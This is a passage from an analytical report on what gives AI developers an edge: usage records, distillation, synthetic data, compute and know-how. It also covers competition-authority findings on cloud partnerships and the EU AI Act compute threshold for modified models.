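Records of how people use a product may be the hardest data for rivals to obtain. Nobody can crawl or buy the trillions of tokens of coding activity that Cursor contributed to Grok 4.5. Reinforcement learning makes such records more valuable. Pre-training could draw on the whole internet, as Kourabi and Patel point out, but developers have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. A company that sees thousands of real tasks a day, and whether users accepted the results, already has a supply of tasks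 to train on.

That is an advantage in post-training as much as in pre-training, so it does not depend on the claim being true. Customers can have this advantage as well as model developers. A customer who runs an open-weight model on its own servers keeps its prompts and results, and Amazon presents this as one of Ergo's main attractions. As more companies do this, their suppliers learn less from them, and the companies have more material for training their own models.

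### Distillation and synthetic data

A developer that can collect enough of a rival's outputs for distillation may not need the rival's licences, archives or user records.

The House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted through distillation. They cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American frontier models. It is much harder to establish that distillation explains much of the progress than that it happened. Doing so would require a comparison with the same models trained without the harvested outputs. The committee chairs also want stronger measures against Chinese developers, which gives them a reason to emphasise theft over skill.

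Developers can also distill models without deception. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 and other open models to generate early post-training data for Inkling. With an open-weight teacher, the student's developer can also read the probability the teacher gives to every token, whereas closed services usually return little more than the text.

Distillation has two limits as a way around the data barrier. A student model can learn only what the teacher model's answers reveal, and Goel and colleagues' experiments with small models suggest that it picks up only some of the teacher's knowledge. Distillation also needs a stronger model to copy, so it helps developers who are behind more than those in the lead. A developer that wants abilities no existing model has must get them another way, such as from its own data or reinforcement learning.

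Synthetic text makes a small archive much easier for a model to learn, but it is little help to a company that lacks the original records. Synthetic tasks help more where software can check the answers. For example, Cursor's method of deleting features from working code produces new problems without any new customers. Developers have no equally easy way to produce realistic legal disputes with trustworthy answers.

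These methods therefore weaken the barrier most for public knowledge, mathematics and code, and least for private facts and for fields where only an expert can judge the result.

### Compute and know-how

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov infers that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

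At the rental price and chip speeds used in the earlier pre-training estimate, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160–375 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, which would raise the figure, but many of the models took considerably less compute than this limit. Most start-ups could not afford a training run on this scale, but a large company could. Developers also have to spend money finding a recipe that works before the final run.

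Kaplan's data include a clear case of progress without better pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic credits reinforcement learning for the gains. GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. Kourabi and Patel write that over the same period, in contrast to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from scaling up pre-training.

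Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* explains that "algorithmic progress" usually means any reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. Some of the progress that Kaplan describes could therefore come from better pre-training text.

Paul reports that Amazon estimates Ergo's base model uses compute 19.6 times as efficiently as Kimi K2's when tested on code, but only 5.9 times as efficiently on documents. Kimi K2 came out about 17 months earlier, so efficiency rose roughly 8-fold a year on code and 3.5-fold a year on documents. A better algorithm would probably help with both kinds of text, so the much larger gain on code suggests that Amazon also used more or better code in training.

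Efficiency gains help followers because the compute needed to match an existing model keeps falling. If the follower's budget stays the same, the time it needs to catch up with today's leader is:

years = ln(leader's compute / follower's compute) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

Suppose the leader used 10²⁶ operations and the follower can afford 4 × 10²⁴, which cost roughly $10 million. The leader then has a 25-fold advantage in compute.

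| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time to match today's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), for pre-training in 2012–2023 | 3 times | 2.9 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 1.8 years |
| MIRI, low estimate for 2023–2025 | 16 times | 1.2 years |
| MIRI, high estimate for 2023–2025 | 60 times | 0.8 years |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single scale to compare models from different years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds faster progress, partly because it considers only the most efficient model at each level of capability and includes post-training. Its figures may also include gains from training on stronger models' outputs, which a leading developer cannot use in the same way.

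The table is optimistic for a typical follower because it assumes that the follower knows every improvement the leaders have made, which the leaders work hard to prevent. When the evaluation group METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the compute figures would have a competitive downside, according to a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

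Some improvements also need large scale to be useful. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* estimates that the Transformer architecture made large training runs 10 to 50 times as efficient, while some other methods gave little benefit or did harm at small scale. A follower with a small budget would gain less from improvements that need scale than the leader does. DeepSeek-V3 is the usual counterexample. Its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, even though export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips. That figure excludes the cost of the experiments that made such an efficient run possible.

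Compute and know-how are therefore hard to separate. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this relationship:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If two laboratories have equally good researchers but one has a tenth of the other's compute for experiments, the laboratory with less compute progresses at 0.1^0.45, or about 35 per cent, of the other's speed. The exponents are assumptions, so the exact figure is unreliable, but that laboratory would need far more or better researchers to make up the difference.

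Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that three leading laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together used 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025. A company with money can rent some of the rest, although it would compete with fast-growing demand for running models and would not have access to the results of its rivals' experiments.

For frontier developers, know-how and the compute needed to produce it are probably scarcer than text. For a company that builds on an open base model, the scarcest input is more likely to be realistic tasks that can be scored reliably.

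### What competition authorities have found

Competition authorities have focused on who controls compute, data and access to customers. In an April 2024 update to its study of foundation models, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments that involved Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It warned that companies that control critical inputs might restrict access to them, that established companies might use their hold on other markets to limit customers' choice of model, and that partnerships might strengthen both kinds of power.

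In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agreements gave the cloud companies shares of revenue and some rights of consultation or control, and committed the developers to spending much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to obtain chips and hire engineers, make it harder for the partners to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lack.

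Both documents describe risks, and neither concludes that a company broke the law. The CMA reviewed each of these three partnerships and decided that none qualified for investigation under its merger rules. Its separate cloud inquiry ended in July 2025 with a recommendation to consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow the CMA to set rules for their conduct.

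The FTC staff's concerns about switching also apply to companies much smaller than OpenAI. A customer that continues training an unfinished Nova model through Amazon's paid service depends on Amazon for both the base model and the computing power. If it trains Ergo instead, it can take the weights elsewhere, though it may lose some of the speed that Amazon's chips provide.

### When a modified model becomes a new one in the EU

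A company that does enough further training can acquire legal duties of its own in the European Union. The EU's AI Act sets obligations for providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on who counts as one. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains, the Commission looks at compute:

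compute used for the modification / compute used to train the original model > 1/3

The threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model, so a company that exceeds it has done more than a quarter of all the training. The 10-billion-parameter example model took 6 × 10²³ operations to pre-train, so if that was all its training, the threshold is 2 × 10²³ operations. A company that continued pre-training it would reach the threshold after 2 × 10²³ / (6 × 10 billion), or about 3.3 trillion tokens.

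| Modification | Compute, relative to the original model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the example model on 2 billion tokens | 0.02% |
| Continued pre-training on 100 billion tokens | 1% |
| Continued pre-training on 3.3 trillion tokens | 33% (the threshold) |
| Composer 2 | about 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570% |

The European Commission expects modifications to pass the threshold only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. This is right for ordinary fine-tuning and most continued pre-training. But if Cursor calculated its published shares using the Commission's counting method, Composer 2 exceeded the threshold by a factor of about nine. Such cases will probably become more common as companies spend more on reinforcement learning.

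A company that does not know and cannot estimate the original model's compute has to use a fixed threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. For the example model, the second figure would lower the limit from 3.3 trillion tokens to about 560 billion. Companies therefore have a good reason to find out, before they start, how many parameters their base model has and how many tokens it was trained on.

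A company whose further training of an existing model passes the threshold has a provider's duties only for its modification, which it must document, while a company that pre-trains its own general-purpose model has those duties for the whole model. The rule therefore gives companies no reason to pre-train and a modest reason to keep further training below the threshold. It does not apply to the original developer, whose further training counts as part of the same model's life cycle, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out.

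Mistakes can be expensive because, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company that plans a long reinforcement learning run on a downloaded model should record the compute as it goes, because a count of training tokens would miss much of it.
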